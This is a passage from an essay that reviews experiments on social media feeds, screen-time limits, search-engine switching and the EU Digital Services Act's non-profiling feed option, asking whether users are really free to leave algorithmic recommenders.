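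Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31 per cent) less a day if they stuck to what they would have chosen in advance. The 22 minutes and the 48 are consistent if each extra minute leads, through habit, to roughly another 0.54 minutes: 22 + 12 + 6 + ... = 48.

Individuals differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy paper, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. Heylighen's premise is therefore about right for the first group and badly wrong for the second. Even heavy users may gain a good deal overall, because people can value a product highly while using it more than they would like.

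The limits reflected more than a passing moment of guilt, though Sugden might doubt that they show what users really want. People could loosen them for the following day whenever they liked, and only about 4 per cent permanently opted out. Their second-order desire to use their phones less lasted for weeks.

The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, when people spent more time on screens. The six apps included browsers, so some of the time wasn't spent on feeds. On the other hand, short videos have spread widely since 2020, and they may be harder to stop watching than anything in the study.

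### Staying because others stay

Some people would like to leave a platform but stay because their friends are on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, studied this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked them how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would get it only if it was at least the amount they had named. Anyone who exaggerated their price therefore risked missing an offer they would have liked.

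The researchers then changed what the other students would do. The table shows average answers from people who used each platform.

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, while the researchers ask the others to do so too | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| The student and all other participants on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

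The first row suggests that students value both platforms highly, but the last suggests that the average user would pay to be rid of them if everyone else left too. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. Students who didn't use the platforms were even keener to remove them. Among users who wished a platform away, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

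Nobody has deceived or forced these students, and any of them could delete the app. But no student can individually choose a campus where the others have deleted it too, however many videos the app offers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that economists usually measure what consumers gain from a product while taking everyone else's use as given. Both platforms benefit students by that measure, but the net effect is negative once the harm to non-users is included.

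Some students may have wanted only a four-week rest from TikTok, rather than a world without it. Asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with the 60 per cent who put a negative value on it in the experiment. For Instagram, 57 per cent of users said they would prefer a world without it, so the two measures don't differ in the same direction for both platforms. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without a maps app.

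The trap also comes mainly from other people's presence rather than the ranking, and students might find an Instagram that showed the newest posts first just as hard to leave. The experiment is good evidence that people can lose out by leaving, but weak evidence about how ranking affects those who stay.

### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to keep people on a platform and change only how it selects and orders posts. Meta worked with academics to do this during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranked feeds.

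People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, some of that time went to competitors, with use of TikTok rising by 36 per cent and YouTube by 20 per cent. On Facebook, politically like-minded sources supplied 48.1 per cent of the content in the chronological feed and 53.7 per cent in the ranked one. The chronological feed had almost half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources.

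None of this had a detectable effect on how polarised people were, what they knew about the election or whether they voted. Related experiments on Facebook also produced no measurable change in polarisation. One removed every reshared post from people's feeds, which cut the share of content from untrustworthy news sources from 6.2 to 2.5 per cent. Another reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third.

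These results should reassure anyone who fears that a feed can easily change its users' politics. But as Iyer notes, three months may be too short, and people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. During an election campaign, many people have also already made up their minds.

Meta also complicated the comparison by making 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment, intended to make untrustworthy news less visible after the vote. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from other Meta data that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in this period. Some of the ranked feed's apparent advantage may therefore have come from temporary measures, although the dates don't match exactly and the two studies defined untrustworthy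 sources differently.

The emergency changes probably helped users, but they also illustrate what Pettit means by domination. The company could change what millions of people saw without telling them, and it later withdrew the protection just as freely. Bagchi and colleagues add that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

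The Meta study took ranking away from people who were used to it. If a ranked feed has lasting effects, removing it might change little even though introducing it had changed a lot. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, could examine both adding and removing ranking because X let users choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. They also didn't need the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

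Before the experiment began, 1,206 of these people had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and people who started on the same feed but stayed on it.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
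| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. The group whose ranking was switched off was three times as large as the other, so too few participants can't explain why it showed no significant effect. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported, how much they disliked the other side or how satisfied they were with their lives. Switching the ranking on moved people slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current news.

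A browser extension recorded what some participants saw. Posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed and 11 per cent of the ranked one. Other shares were higher in the ranked feed. Posts from political activists went from 22 to 27 per cent, conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, and liberal posts only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these users would keep seeing the activists after turning the ranking off. To check this, the researchers looked at what the chronological tab would have shown each person at the end of the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher for people who had used the ranked feed than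 for people who had stayed on the chronological one. This comparison rests on a small sample, but it suggests that people who try the ranking and then leave it don't get their old feed back.

However, no participant had the ranking switched on and then off again. The people who lost it had chosen or accepted it beforehand, and the people who gained it had deliberately avoided it. The two groups may differ in relevant ways, and Gauthier and colleagues mention a desire for control as one possibility. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but differences in personality could still explain it. Seven weeks without ranking may also be too short to undo the effects of much longer use.

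This is some of the most direct evidence available for Goertzel's worry about how a network forms its members. The feed changed what people thought was important, and its influence continued after they stopped using it because they still followed accounts it had shown them. But they chose to follow those accounts, and discovering a writer one agrees with isn't a loss of freedom. The effects seemed concentrated among Republicans and independents, which could mean that the feed introduced people to opinions they were already disposed to share. The evidence also comes from one platform under one owner, X in 2023, and a different ranking might push people in another direction or in none.

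### Paying people to leave Google

Leaving a search engine should be easy, because users don't lose contact with friends when they switch. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, 96 per cent of whom mostly used Google. A browser extension recorded their searches for two months after the first survey.

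The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and helped them set it. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. The help had removed the effort of switching, so that effort wasn't what kept the rest on Google.

The researchers offered other Google users money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent of those offered $10 accepted. When the two weeks ended, those who had accepted had to choose again, with no payment, and 33 per cent kept Bing. That is about 19 per cent of everyone offered $10 (0.58 × 0.33), whereas only 1.2 per cent of people who chose without trying Bing first picked it. Of those who kept Bing, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected. Apparently, many Google users had been satisfied partly because they underestimated Bing.

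A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and 81 per cent agreed. With no further intervention, 60 per cent of those who had switched were still using Bing after two weeks, and 46 per cent after two months. Of those who stayed, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing, but 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

Noticing that a ranking has got worse doesn't necessarily make people leave it. For some of the people paid to use Bing for two weeks, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on every page, much as experimenters had done to students in the laboratory. These users rated Bing's results as less relevant, so they noticed that something was wrong, but Bing's share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower. That difference could be due to chance, although the true figure could be as high as 9 points.

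Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users pay no attention to their default search engine. If everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent. Most people would still choose Google, and making Bing everyone's default would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each. The participants took surveys online and were better educated than most Americans, so the general public may be even less attentive.

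### The European right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to let users leave a ranked feed without leaving the platform. It requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria their recommenders use. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to change their choice easily and at any time. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to analyse or predict someone's behaviour and preferences. The online guide *Recommender systems* gives a chronological feed and a random selection as examples that would comply.

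A feed without profiling can still be ranked. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, Tubefilter (2023) reported that it would show videos popular in the user's area and videos from accounts the user followed. The company still decides the order, and popular videos still get the best places, but the order no longer adapts to the individual. This removes the feedback that let Tom's booking company steer him.

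Users who want something between full profiling and none have few choices. The DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024) found that Meta's platforms and TikTok mainly let people filter out particular words or hashtags, and it expressed doubt about how useful a completely impersonal feed would be. Someone who wants fewer celebrity videos and more from local musicians may get little help from word filters or an impersonal feed.

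Campaigners say the companies have also made the option hard to use. In April 2025 the German civil rights organisation GFF and three other groups complained that Meta had made its alternative feed counter-intuitive to choose and impossible to set as the default (GFF, 2025). The Dutch group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over the same problem. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta over how hard it was to find the option on Facebook and Instagram and save it permanently (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). Meta appealed, but in January 2026 it made the required changes for Dutch users.

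European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026), a network, has since filed a similar complaint against YouTube. EDRi argues that if profiling is the default and the alternative is hidden in complex menus, the safeguard becomes "largely symbolic". These groups are parties to the disputes, and the YouTube case is still a complaint. But the Amsterdam ruling shows that a platform can offer a formal way out that a court considers too hard to use.

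### Satisfaction or friction?

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many Europeans use the option. The closest figure comes from X, where 24 per cent of the American users in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using the chronological feed before the study began. These were active users reporting their own settings. X also put the two feeds in neighbouring tabs, so the share could be much lower where the alternative is harder to find.

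Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, because the share of people who use an option depends both on how many would prefer it and on how many of those find it and act. If 2 per cent of users choose a feed without profiling, it could be that only 2 per cent want one and all of them have found it and switched, or that 20 per cent want one and only a tenth of them have. Heylighen's claim that people get as much freedom as they want would be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

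Experiments can separate these cases by making an option easy to find and seeing what happens. Ease of use matters a great deal for screen-time limits. Most phones and platforms have tools for setting them, but Allcott and colleagues report that people rarely use these tools, partly because they are hidden in settings menus. When surveys in their experiment guided people through the process, 89 per cent set limits at some point, although only about a quarter had expressed interest beforehand. Ease of use can't account for the whole difference, because the guidance may have pushed some people into setting limits and the experimental limits were harder to override than the built-in ones.

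Two weeks of experience with another search engine changed people's choices a good deal, while simply making the choice easy had almost no effect. People can therefore be satisfied with a recommender, and free to leave it, without knowing whether they would be happier elsewhere. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that they have compared the alternatives.

All of these causes may apply to feeds, along with one more, because the company that benefits from the default also designs the alternative. Someone who tries TikTok without profiling, gets videos that are popular nearby and goes back to the personalised feed has made a sensible choice between the two. She might have preferred a feed she could adjust herself if she had been offered one. People in the Meta study spent less time on chronological feeds, which may mean that they missed good recommendations, were glad to stop sooner, or both.

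Regulators could learn more from the Dutch changes by obtaining usage figures from Meta and comparing the Netherlands with Belgium before and after January 2026. If use of the alternative feed rose sharply only among the Dutch, that would suggest friction had been holding people back. If there were no rise, researchers could pay a random group to use the alternative for a few weeks and then let them choose, as Allcott and colleagues did with Bing. Those who went back to the ranked feed would at least have tried the alternative first.
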